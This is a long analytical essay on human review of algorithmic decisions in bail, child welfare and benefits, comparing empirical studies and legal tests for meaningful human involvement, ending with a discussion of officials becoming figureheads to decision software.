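Measuring whether the judge decided better is harder. If a defendant has to pay cash bail, nobody learns how that person would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation gets around this. The two groups of defendants were alike, so about the same share of each would have behaved well on a signature bond. If the judge gives fewer of those people a signature bond in one group, the judge must be imposing needless cash bail on more of them. The change in the judge's error rate is therefore:

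$$\Delta\text{error} = \Delta P(\text{signature bond, misconduct}) - \Delta P(\text{signature bond, no misconduct})$$

Both terms on the right are observable. Suppose seeing the score leads the judge to give signature bonds to four more people in every hundred. If two of them later offend and two do not, the judge has made two new mistakes and corrected two old ones, so the error rate is unchanged.

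Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's accuracy, and found that the tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have offended. A large language model of the time also did worse than the judge. The analysis treated needless cash bail and a missed offender as equally bad errors, and it used interim data on a single judge.

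The trial may have affected how that judge used the score. A judge who sees scores in half of all cases might learn from them and apply what they learned to the other half, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it was. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations with the Dane County data to examine how much changes in a judge's responsiveness could alter the trial's estimate.

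### Whether overruling the score helps

Judges elsewhere have done much worse than the one in Dane County. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) examined bail decisions in a US city and found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, according to the paper's abstract.

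These findings are compatible with those from Dane County. One judge there may have been unusually good. The tool's recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions in most disagreements, so the judge may have outperformed it just by being more lenient.

Other American judges tend to err in the opposite direction. New York City's tool estimates whether a defendant will return to court. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) compares the tool's recommendations from 2021 to 2023 with judges' decisions.

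| Charge | Tool recommended release without conditions | Judges granted it |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 78% |

Judges must have departed from the tool in at least 54 per cent of violent felony cases. That doesn't mean they were wrong, because they may have had concerns other than whether the defendant would return to court.

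A study from the research organisation RAND is better evidence that such caution achieves little. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15 per cent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 per cent of the time, while 22 per cent followed them more than 70 per cent of the time. The judges who followed them most released over three times as many defendants as those who followed them least, but the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate, so the many additional detentions by stricter judges had no measurable benefit to public safety.

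Overrides have also both widened and narrowed racial gaps. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that the screening tool in Allegheny County would have produced larger racial disparities alone than the workers did. Grimon and Mills found that workers guarded against the extra investigations of Hispanic and low-income children that the algorithm alone might have caused, and that the score led workers to investigate fewer low-risk Black children.

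In courts, discretion has more often hurt Black defendants. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* summarises an earlier paper by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool's recommendations more, so white defendants benefited more from its leniency. In Virginia, judges were more likely to be lenient to a high-scoring white defendant than to a Black defendant with the same score. RAND's researchers found that racial gaps in detention shrank as judges followed the recommendations more.

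### When officials should defer

If most judges make worse decisions when they overrule an algorithm, they should arguably overrule it less often. An official who approves nearly everything an accurate system produces may be serving the public well, even if the approval is a rubber stamp.

The case for deference is stronger than it first appears, because a good reason to doubt a system is often not good enough to overrule it. Take a yes-or-no decision in which both kinds of mistake are equally bad. An override helps only if the system is more likely to be wrong than right in that case. If $e$ is the system's usual error rate, a warning sign in the file justifies an override only when:

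$$\frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{system wrong})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{system right})} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

If a system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, overriding it whenever a warning sign appears reduces errors only if the sign is more than nine times as common in cases the system gets wrong as in cases it gets right. Suppose an official notices something odd in 60 per cent of the wrong cases and 10 per cent of the right ones, which is six times as often. In 1,000 cases, overriding the system each time would correct 60 mistakes and make 90 new ones.

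But the two mistakes are seldom equally bad. If failing to visit an abused child is ten times as bad as visiting a safe family, the same official should send an investigator in all 150 cases, because finding 60 abused children outweighs making 90 needless visits.

Whether a system is better than an official also depends on the purpose of the decision. Virginia's judges departed from a forecast of reoffending partly because they thought young people deserved less punishment. In the version of their study published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that strict adherence to the forecast would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for young people. More accurate forecasts cannot settle whether that trade-off is good. Bail is a better setting for judging overrides by their accuracy, because the decision depends much more on predicting what the defendant will do.

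The system may also lack the most important fact. The score that Haim and Vaithianathan studied left out what the caller had just reported, which is the main thing the law asks a screening team to consider, so a team that always deferred to the score would ignore the allegation. A judge's private impressions deserve less trust, since the overrides in Angelova and colleagues' study were mostly no better than chance even though the judges had more information than the algorithm.

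Deference is riskiest when the system's errors affect many people in the same way. Judges make mistakes too, but their mistakes differ, and the contrast between a strict judge in one courtroom and a lenient one in the next can alert people to a problem. If every hotline worker in Allegheny County had followed the score on the screen, the database fault would have misled all of them, and their decisions would have shown no sign of it.

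The measure of a tool's success can also be flawed. The tool in Grimon and Mills's trial predicted whether the agency would remove a child from home. If the agency had removed too many children from poor families in the past, a tool that predicted more such removals would score well for accuracy, and officials who shared the agency's assumptions would see nothing wrong. Grimon and Mills avoided much of this problem by judging the results from hospital records, which the agency did not control.

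### Why these officials overrule the system

The judges and social workers in these studies work under several conditions that differ from those of officials who sign whatever they receive. No study has randomly varied these conditions and measured overrides, so the explanations that follow are hypotheses.

The most plausible explanation for the hotline workers' success is that they had their own information. They had heard what the caller said and could open the correct records even when the score was wrong. De-Arteaga and her colleagues consider this access a key reason the workers did well. The Gaza officers who approved a target after checking only that he was a man had no comparable knowledge of him. The hotline workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and her colleagues ask whether staff hired later would do as well.

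Reviewers do not seem to need generous amounts of time to avoid rubber-stamping. The teams in Grimon and Mills's trial had minutes for each family. New York judges have only a very short time to weigh dozens of factors, according to ideas42 (2021), a behavioural science organisation that studied them. They still depart from the tool very often, though speed may harm the quality of their overrides. A few minutes may be enough for an experienced person who already has the relevant facts, but 20 seconds is probably too little for anyone.

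Professional standing probably makes it easier to disagree with an algorithm. Virginia's legislature appoints judges for eight-year terms, and judges expect to use their own judgement. An interview study summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute attributes judges' resistance to risk tools partly to the organisations they work in. But professional standing is not essential, because hotline workers, who are ordinary employees, also overruled their tool, sometimes after persuading a supervisor.

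The effort it takes to override a tool may matter more. Virginia judges must give written reasons for a sentence outside the guidelines. The risk tool only added a lighter option to the guidelines, so judges could still give low-risk defendants the usual jail term without explaining why. This may be one reason so many did. In Allegheny County, the slight automation bias appeared in cases where workers needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the tool. This fits the same explanation, but those cases also had the highest predicted risk, so workers had more reason to agree with the tool.

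It is less clear that having to justify a decision in person helps. Judges have to face the defendant and announce the result, which may discourage careless approval, but public exposure can also push them towards the choice that is safest for themselves. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

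*Triage Score* (2026) describes a trial in four Utah counties where judges used the same assessment as in Dane County but decided from a file on a screen, without seeing the defendant. Comparing the two places could help test the effect of a hearing. If the Utah judges followed the score much more closely than those in Dane County, that would support the idea that meeting the defendant matters, though the two states' judges and laws also differ. A cleaner test would randomly assign similar cases within one court to a hearing or a paper review, then compare how often judges overrule the score and how often they are right to do so.

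## How the law tells real review from a signature

Judges and hotline workers who often overrule their software are plainly making the decisions themselves. When an official approves almost everything the software recommends, a court may have to work out whether a person made the decision. That can determine whether the person affected has a right to contest the result. Under some legal tests, the answer depends on the reviewer's powers and knowledge. Under others, it depends on how heavily the outcome relies on the software.

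### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. EU regulators read this as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects. It has exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most to governments, because a parliament can use it to let an agency fully automate a decision.

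Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation could try to avoid it by having somebody sign. The EU data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their 2018 guidelines, which say that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement and that oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

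An official who never opens the file would fail these conditions, and so would one whose manager has forbidden changes. The conditions do not mention time, though nobody can consider all the relevant data in a few seconds. They are weakest against habitual deference. An official with full powers, good training and a complete file may still approve whatever the screen shows, and a regulator would then have to argue that this person did not actually influence the result.

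Article 22 also stops applying once a person has some real influence on the decision, however poor the review was. The Dutch officials who handled flagged childcare claims could approve or reduce them, so those decisions were probably not solely automated, even though nobody told the officials why the model had selected the family. When the system approved unflagged claims by itself, those decisions were solely automated, but few parents would have wanted to contest them.

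### When the score is already the decision

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case in which one company calculated a score and another used it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and withheld how it weighted each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

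The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that had referred the case said a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were concerned about a gap in protection, because the lender responsible for the refusal could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, denied having made any decision.

The ruling concerned two private companies, but its reasoning could extend to an agency that signs decisions based on another body's risk score. A court would then need to know how strongly officials drew on the score, and a high rate of agreement alone would not show that. Suppose officials in two benefits offices agree with a score in 95 per cent of cases. When the score is hidden, the first office's decisions still match it 93 per cent of the time, but the second's only 60 per cent. The first office would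 hardly be drawing on the score. An agency could measure this by withholding the score in a random share of cases, as the Dane County trial did.

### Uber's reviewers and the burden of proof

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined a company's review process in April 2023. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, and said that its software had only flagged them and specialist staff had made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had failed to show that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic.

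Uber is a private company, but Article 22 applies to most government agencies in the same way. The ruling matters mainly for its treatment of evidence. A driver cannot see what happens in a company's back office, and a benefit claimant cannot see what an official read before signing. If the organisation has to prove that the review was real, poor records count against it, whereas they would usually help it win if the claimant had to prove that the review was empty.

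In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection regulator. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026), a compliance trainer's account of the fine, reports that software temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud and permanently removed some with low ratings. The Dutch regulator also penalised Uber for not telling drivers that the decisions were automated. Uber is appealing, and says that people are now involved in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them.

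### The United Kingdom's new rules

On 5 February 2026 the United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 with four new articles. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

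Article 22B keeps a general restriction only for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An agency may automate other significant decisions if it follows Article 22C, which requires it to inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

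The statute now makes clear that a signature alone is not enough, but it also makes it easier for an agency to have no reviewer. An agency that admits to automating a decision can usually continue if it offers the safeguards, so it has less reason to employ somebody just to click "approve". This makes the review that follows a complaint more important, and that reviewer could also rubber-stamp the decision. Article 22D adds the risk that a minister could declare the review of their own department's system meaningful. Clear regulations could also help by setting a standard that the word "meaningful" leaves open.

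*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September 2026, takes a demanding view of what counts as meaningful human involvement. It warns that people harmed by AI may be unable to get redress under a patchy set of laws. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, quotes the committee's statement that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee argues that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer also needs permission to act on that view and enough time to do so. The report does not change the law, but it gives courts and ministers a fuller account of what "meaningful" could require.

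### The duty to inquire

Courts can identify an empty review using older public law that doesn't mention computers. In 1976 the education secretary ordered the council in Tameside, near Manchester, to carry out its predecessor's plan for comprehensive schools. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

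Lawyers now call this the Tameside duty of inquiry. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps*, an academic review of the case law, treats it as part of the requirement that public bodies act rationally. An official who approves a refusal without opening the file has probably breached the duty. A related rule prevents a public body from abdicating its discretion or restricting its future use of it (Brasted, Marlow and colleagues, *Public and Administrative Law 2025*, 2025). A manager who told staff always to accept a system's recommendation could break this rule even if every recommendation were sound.

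The duty to consider everything the law requires is useful for judging decisions based on AI summaries, which most tests of automated decisions do not address well. In a 2005 case about a herbal remedy, the Court of Appeal accepted that ministers may rely on a briefing from officials if it includes everything the ministers are legally bound to consider. By the same logic, an asylum official could rely on an AI summary of an interview, but the decision would be open to challenge if the summary left out an arrest on which the claim depended.

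Tameside's weakness is that the court requires only reasonable steps and largely lets the public body decide how thorough to be. The claimant must show that the inquiry was irrationally thin. A department with thousands of similar cases could answer that it had tested its software and that reading each file in full would be disproportionate. The duty also depends on what the statute requires the official to decide. If it sets the level of support at whatever a formula produces, the official has little to inquire into.

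South Wales Police used live facial recognition in public places and pointed out that an officer always looked at a match before acting on it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that this check did not satisfy the force's equality duty, because the force had never properly investigated whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges remarked that people also make mistakes in identification. So a public body may have to examine the system itself, even if its reviewers are conscientious.

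### Does a decision need a mind behind it?

In *Pintarich* (2018), Australia's Federal Court considered a letter that a tax official had generated by entering some details into a computer template. The official did not see the finished letter before it went out. It appeared to accept about A$839,000 as full payment of a taxpayer's debt, including interest. He paid, and the tax office then asked for more interest.

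The judges held, two to one, that the tax office had not decided to waive the interest. A decision normally requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but nobody had concluded that Pintarich could stop paying. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to change as agencies automated more of their work, and that a person who received such a letter was entitled to treat it as a decision.

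The taxpayer lost under the majority's approach, even though it seems to protect human decision-making. An agency could use the same reasoning to disown other letters its software sent. That reasoning could also leave people without an appeal, since many rights of review apply only when there is a decision to review. Parliaments can avoid this by treating a system's output as the decision of a named official, as many Australian statutes do.

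Many rubber-stamped approvals would pass the test in *Pintarich*, which requires an official to give the outcome some thought but does not require that thought to be independent or well informed. An official who sees that the computer has assigned level 3, accepts it and presses approve has reached a conclusion.

### The EU AI Act's oversight requirements

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates how a system is designed, before anybody uses it to decide a case. It requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used for public benefits, policing, migration and the courts, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary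 competence, training and authority, and support them.

The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but making overseers aware of it is a modest requirement. In a European Commission experiment, professionals who had read a warning about a discriminatory AI still let it influence their choices. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments can exempt police and border authorities where they consider this disproportionate.

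High-risk systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits and policing. The Act as passed in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems they were already using into compliance. An agency may therefore run a high-risk system for years before Article 14 applies to it.

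The Act also leaves out a lot of government software, because its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Article 14 would not have covered Robodebt's income averaging, for example. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, applies to automated processing of personal data whatever the technology.

### Colorado presumes that a visible score matters

The most detailed test is in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies where a tool's output "materially influences" an important decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. California's rules take effect the same day and cover a tool only if a business uses it to decide without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement there requires a reviewer who knows how to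 interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

The Colorado attorney general adopted detailed rules in November 2026. Under these, if a tool scores, ranks or classifies a person and the decision-maker sees the result before or during the decision, the state presumes that it had a material influence. An organisation can rebut the presumption. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a commentary for recruiters, relevant evidence includes the following:

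- an independent review of substantial information other than the output
- the time reasonably necessary to do it
- authority to conduct the review
- expertise in the subject
- a decision that departed from the output.

The rules give the example of a hiring manager who interviews the candidates, studies their work samples and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but evidence of the interviews and the work samples can probably rebut it. A manager who simply picks the first name on the ranked list cannot rebut it.

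The presumption solves the problem that SCHUFA left open, because nobody has to measure how strongly a person drew on a score. It also fits the European Commission's experiment, where advice that participants largely discounted still shifted the group's choices. For the same reason, the rebuttal may be too easy to make, since a manager can study every work sample and still be swayed by the score.

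If the presumption stands, the consequences are mostly procedural. The organisation must explain an adverse decision to the person within 30 days and, if the person asks for a human review, finish it within 45 days. Under the statute's strict definition of "meaningful human review", the reviewer must have authority and training, consider the available primary evidence, know the main factors behind the output, and not default to it. Staney reports that AI may not assist in this second review. But the organisation has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could be a large exception.

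The statute's reach into government is uncertain. It covers public benefits and essential government services, but its duties fall on a "person doing business in Colorado", which describes a contractor better than a state agency. It also excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer. A summary that omits a crucial fact could therefore fall outside the law, even if it influences a decision more than a score would.

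Businesses have had other complaints. Commenting on an August draft of the rules, the law firm Seyfarth said Colorado might require far more compliance work than the statute suggested. As of early December, the rules were not final. A court order in a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had also paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling.

### What an agency would have to prove

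The tests differ most in what they require of the reviewer.

| Test | Authority | Competence | Information | Time | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Yes | Yes | All relevant data | Not mentioned | Actual influence on the result |
| UK Article 22A | Left to "meaningful" | Left to "meaningful" | Left to "meaningful" | Left to "meaningful" | Extent of profiling is relevant |
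| UK Joint Committee's view | Added by Crick | Not mentioned | Well informed | Added by Crick | Objective view of one's own |
| Tameside | No | No | Reasonable inquiries | No | Must not abdicate discretion, under a related rule |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes, with training | System's limits and output | Only through "support" | Awareness of automation bias |
| Colorado's rebuttal | Yes | Yes | Substantial other evidence | Yes | Independent analysis |

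*SCHUFA* and *Pintarich* do not fit the table, because *SCHUFA* depended on the weight given to the score and *Pintarich* on whether anybody reached a conclusion. Among the adopted legal tests, only Colorado's mentions the reviewer's time. The others' omission is surprising, since time is what agencies most often hope to save and is easy to check in a computer log.

Two government cases show how much the tests differ. Delegates in Australia's aged care system must approve the level of home support that an algorithm sets. Hotline workers in Allegheny County see a risk score for a family but can decide for themselves whether to send an investigator. Most of these laws do not apply in either place, so the results below are hypothetical.

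| Test | Aged care delegate | Allegheny hotline worker |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Fails, because the level is fixed | Passes |
| SCHUFA | The algorithm's level is the decision | The score is probably not the decision |
| UK Article 22A | Fails | Passes |
| Tameside | Probably passes | Passes |
| *Pintarich* | Probably passes | Passes |
| EU AI Act | Fails, if the algorithm counts as AI | Probably passes |
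| Colorado's rebuttal | Fails | Passes, if the county keeps records |

The delegate probably satisfies *Tameside* and *Pintarich*, even though the approval is a rubber stamp. If the law does fix the level, the delegate only has to find out what the algorithm produced and conclude that it applies. These older rules require officials to address the question the statute gives them, so they offer little protection when the statute leaves nothing to decide.

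Failing Article 22 would not necessarily make the aged care system unlawful in Europe. A parliament could pass a law authorising the system to make automated decisions, provided the law included suitable safeguards. Officials would still have no power to raise anyone's level, but the agency could no longer present the delegate's approval as a human decision.

The hotline workers do well on every test, but they were worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. None of these tests would reveal that weakness, because an agency can prove that its reviewers have authority, competence, information, time and independence without measuring how many of the system's errors they catch.

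### Green's case against human oversight policies

Green starts from this gap and examines 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. They take three approaches. Twenty of them, all enacted or proposed legislation, restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Others emphasise the official's discretion to depart from the system. In *Loomis* (2016), for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. The most demanding approach requires human involvement to be meaningful, as a Washington State law on facial recognition does for high-impact decisions.

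Green argues that all three kinds of policy rest on the untested assumption that people can do what the policies require of them. A ban on solely automated decisions still lets agencies rely heavily on an algorithm, as long as a person is involved. Discretion helps only if people know when to use it, and the experiments suggest they often do not. Policies that call for meaningful involvement tend to rely on training and explanations, which have a weak record.

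The first flaw leads to a second, because legislators who expect a reviewer to catch errors may permit a system they would otherwise reject. The policy then makes a bad algorithm look safe without improving it. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the official at the bottom of the hierarchy, who may never have had a fair chance of spotting the mistake.

The argument about false reassurance is the stronger of the two. The Gaza officer who called himself a stamp of approval was part of a procedure that the military could describe as human control. Green's claim about ability is too sweeping given later work, such as Grimon and Mills's trial with child welfare teams. People can sometimes work well with an algorithm, though success in one agency is no reason to assume it in another.

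Green's two-stage remedy, which he calls institutional oversight, would allow for such cases. An agency would first justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that any human review it proposes works. It would then publish this justification and could not use the system until the public had reviewed it and a democratic process had approved it. If the algorithm violated basic rights or was untrustworthy, adding a reviewer would not make it acceptable.

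Robodebt would have struggled at the first stage, because the department's own comparison in 2014 had already cast doubt on averaged debts.

### Replies and institutional alternatives

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers put people into automated processes too casually. They describe a trap in which policymakers list what people and machines each do well, then assume that combining them will give the best of both. They identify nine roles that a person might play, including correcting decisions, justifying them, taking over in an emergency, treating somebody with dignity, and serving as a "warm body" mainly to protect human jobs.

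This complicates Green's demand for evidence, because the right evidence depends on the human's role. A welfare officer who explains a refusal face to face may be worth having even if the officer catches no errors, but the agency could not then claim that the officer makes its decisions more accurate. Crootof and her colleagues want lawmakers to state the role they intend and give the person the means to perform it. Most of the laws in the table do not state the role.

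Others think that good management can make individual review work. Hennis, whose firm sells compliance training, argues that reviewers should be able to reach a different outcome from the system's, and should do so often enough to prove that they can. They also need to know why the system flagged a person, and to have the time, training and standing to disagree. Colorado's rules similarly treat departing from the system's output as evidence of real review. The West Point cadets' results give this view some support, though they cannot show that training made the difference.

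Monitoring how often reviewers override the software would expose an office where nobody disagrees with a poor system. But no fixed rate of overrides counts as enough, and if the software is accurate, a manager who wants to prove that review is real may push staff to change correct results. Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them would be a better test, but none of the laws requires it.

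Caputo argues that American administrative law has accumulated so much procedure that government has become slower and harder to understand. A recent revision of the national air quality standard for fine particles took three years to change one number, and officials had to process 700,000 comments. If institutional oversight required a public justification and a vote for every algorithm, agencies might avoid useful tools or use them without calling them algorithms. The approval could also become a rubber stamp, with a committee signing a long document that nobody has read closely.

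Limiting the requirement to high-stakes systems, as Green does, would reduce the burden. The UK's Joint Committee has made a similar recommendation, calling for prior approval of high-risk systems and an independent statutory body to oversee AI. Johann Laux's 2024 paper, as summarised by Crick, focuses on the institution around the reviewer, including its incentives and its capacity to support honest disagreement. This overlaps with Green's proposal but does not require giving up on the reviewer.

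Approval before launch is also little guarantee of how a system will work afterwards, because a supplier can change the model overnight. Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger", which would require a new public process for any update that effectively amends the rule an agency applies. For example, if an update gave more weight to missed appointments and thousands more claimants lost benefits as a result, the agency would have to treat it as a change of policy. A routine fix that left people's results the same would not need a new process.

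Neither kind of approval helps a person whose circumstances nobody foresaw. A public body could test a benefits formula on 10,000 past cases, find it accurate, and then meet a claimant whose payroll records were lost when their employer went bankrupt. That claimant needs an official who can listen, look for other evidence and change the result.

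## Whether officials become figureheads without any AI intending it

An official can keep the right to sign a decision after losing control of it. The official is then a figurehead, a person who holds formal authority over decisions that someone or something else determines. The argument that software can bring this about by itself has five steps:

1. A law or policy gives an official the right to decide.
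2. Software prepares the decision, and checking its work costs the official more than approving it.
3. Officials with many cases therefore check only a few.
4. In the other cases, the outcome is whatever the preparation made it.
5. The official keeps the right to decide, but control of most outcomes has moved to whatever or whoever prepared them.

Officials can become figureheads even if the software has no aims, as with the averaging formula in Robodebt, and the officers who apply it are not lazy. Suppose approving a case takes one minute, a proper check takes 20, and the system is wrong in 2 per cent of cases. An official who checks every case spends an average of 950 extra minutes, or nearly 16 hours, per error. A manager who counts finished files will see the lost hours but may never hear about the error.

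The argument is weakest at the third step. American judges and child welfare workers often overrule their tools. The hotline workers in Allegheny County already knew what the caller had said, so checking took little effort. Officials are more likely to become figureheads where checking would mean rebuilding the case from scratch. The fifth step also does not establish who or what gained the control that officials lost.

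### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of how decision-makers become figureheads in human organizations. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over what is decided. The paper's examples include company boards swayed by top executives, and top executives who often rubber-stamp their own divisions' projects.

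In the model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) face several possible projects that look identical at first. At least one would be very bad for each of them, so a person who knows nothing would rather do nothing than pick at random. The principal studies the projects and learns what they are worth with probability $E$. The agent does so with probability $e$. An informed principal picks her own favourite. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because it is worth something to her on average and her own guess might be disastrous. The agent therefore has real authority with probability:

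$$(1-E)\,e$$

In a hypothetical example, an agent is informed 95 per cent of the time, while the share of cases the principal knows about falls from 90 per cent to 5 per cent.

| | Principal informed in 90% of cases | Principal informed in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Principal controls the choice | 90% | 5% |
| Agent controls the choice | 9.5% | 90.25% |
| Neither knows enough to act | 0.5% | 4.75% |

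In both columns, the principal can reject any proposal, so her formal authority is the same. But the agent's real authority rises from about 0.10 to 0.90.

She may also have good reason to let this happen. Let $B$ be the value to her of her favourite project, and $\alpha$ the share of that value she gets on average from the agent's favourite. Before counting the cost of her own effort, she can expect:

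$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.9, this comes to about $0.99B$ when she is informed in 90 per cent of cases and $0.86B$ when she is informed in 5 per cent. By moving from the first level to the second, she loses nearly all her control but only about an eighth of the benefit. If the extra study would be a greater burden to her than that loss, approving proposals unread is the sensible choice.

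The gain from a little more checking is $(1-\alpha e)B$, which shrinks as the agent improves. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, it falls from $0.55B$ when the agent is informed half the time to about $0.15B$ when the agent is informed 95 per cent of the time. So a principal has less reason to check better advice, even if she never grows bored or complacent. Aghion and Tirole also show that she checks each agent less when she supervises more of them and is more likely to rubber-stamp an urgent decision. An agency that buys software to process more cases faster with the same staff creates both conditions.

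The agent in the model is a person who gets a private benefit from his favourite project. The formula for real authority does not depend on that benefit, so it also applies to software that has no interests. In the model, an agent who expects to be overruled less often also works harder to find good projects, which partly makes up for the principal's loss of control. This effect does not carry over to software, because a program that assesses benefits claims does not examine them more closely when officials stop rejecting its results.

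In the model, an agent who lacks the facts admits it and proposes nothing, but many programs return an answer anyway. If officials cannot tell those answers from informed ones, they will approve them too, and the system will determine 95 per cent of outcomes in the example rather than 90.

Finally, the principal in the model can always reverse a proposal if she knows enough, but Australia's aged care delegates cannot choose another level of home support. The rules make them figureheads, and more time or better information would not change that.

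### Whether the system rules

One answer is that the system itself now governs. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of governance in which algorithms organise the data behind decisions and so structure and limit what people can do. He says he does not mean computers that seize power for their own ends. The term comes from the sociologist Aneesh, who contrasted algocracies with markets, where prices guide people's actions, and bureaucracies, where laws and regulations do. The three can overlap. For example, a benefits office that runs on software is both a bureaucracy and an algocracy.

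Danaher worries less about privacy than about opacity, where people cannot follow the reasoning behind decisions that bind them. He adapts an argument by the philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If a decision's legitimacy depends on good outcomes, then a group that is better at reaching them seems entitled to decide. The same reasoning favours handing decisions to an algorithm that reaches better outcomes, even if nobody understands it. Danaher resists this conclusion because he thinks legitimacy also depends on the procedure, including whether people can understand it and take part. Even so, he doubts that society can either resist algocracy or adapt to it without giving up other things it values.

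His definition helps describe how an official's choices narrow. But it covers both the Allegheny hotline, where workers ignored many scores, and the aged care algorithm, which nobody may overrule. It does not identify who could widen the choices again.

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, makes a stronger claim, that governing power moves to the layer that filters records and drafts decisions while the ruler goes on signing. Niu illustrates this with three episodes from imperial China:

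- At the Qin court, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. He later had the officials who called it a deer prosecuted, so nobody dared to correct him again.
- Under the Tang, palace eunuchs who had started as messengers came to control which reports reached the emperor first. A famine that he read about after approving a war could not affect his decision.
- The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to keep all power himself, but he could not read everything. Secretaries began attaching a draft reply to each document, and later emperors mostly approved the drafts in red ink.

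The Ming case fits the figurehead argument best, because the secretaries' influence grew out of the emperor's workload rather than a plot. The Qin case fits badly because, according to the chronicle that Niu quotes, Zhao Gao was testing the court before a revolt, so the episode shows what an ambitious minister can do. The Ming secretaries and eunuchs had ambitions too, so even the Ming case cannot show what would have happened if the drafters had none.

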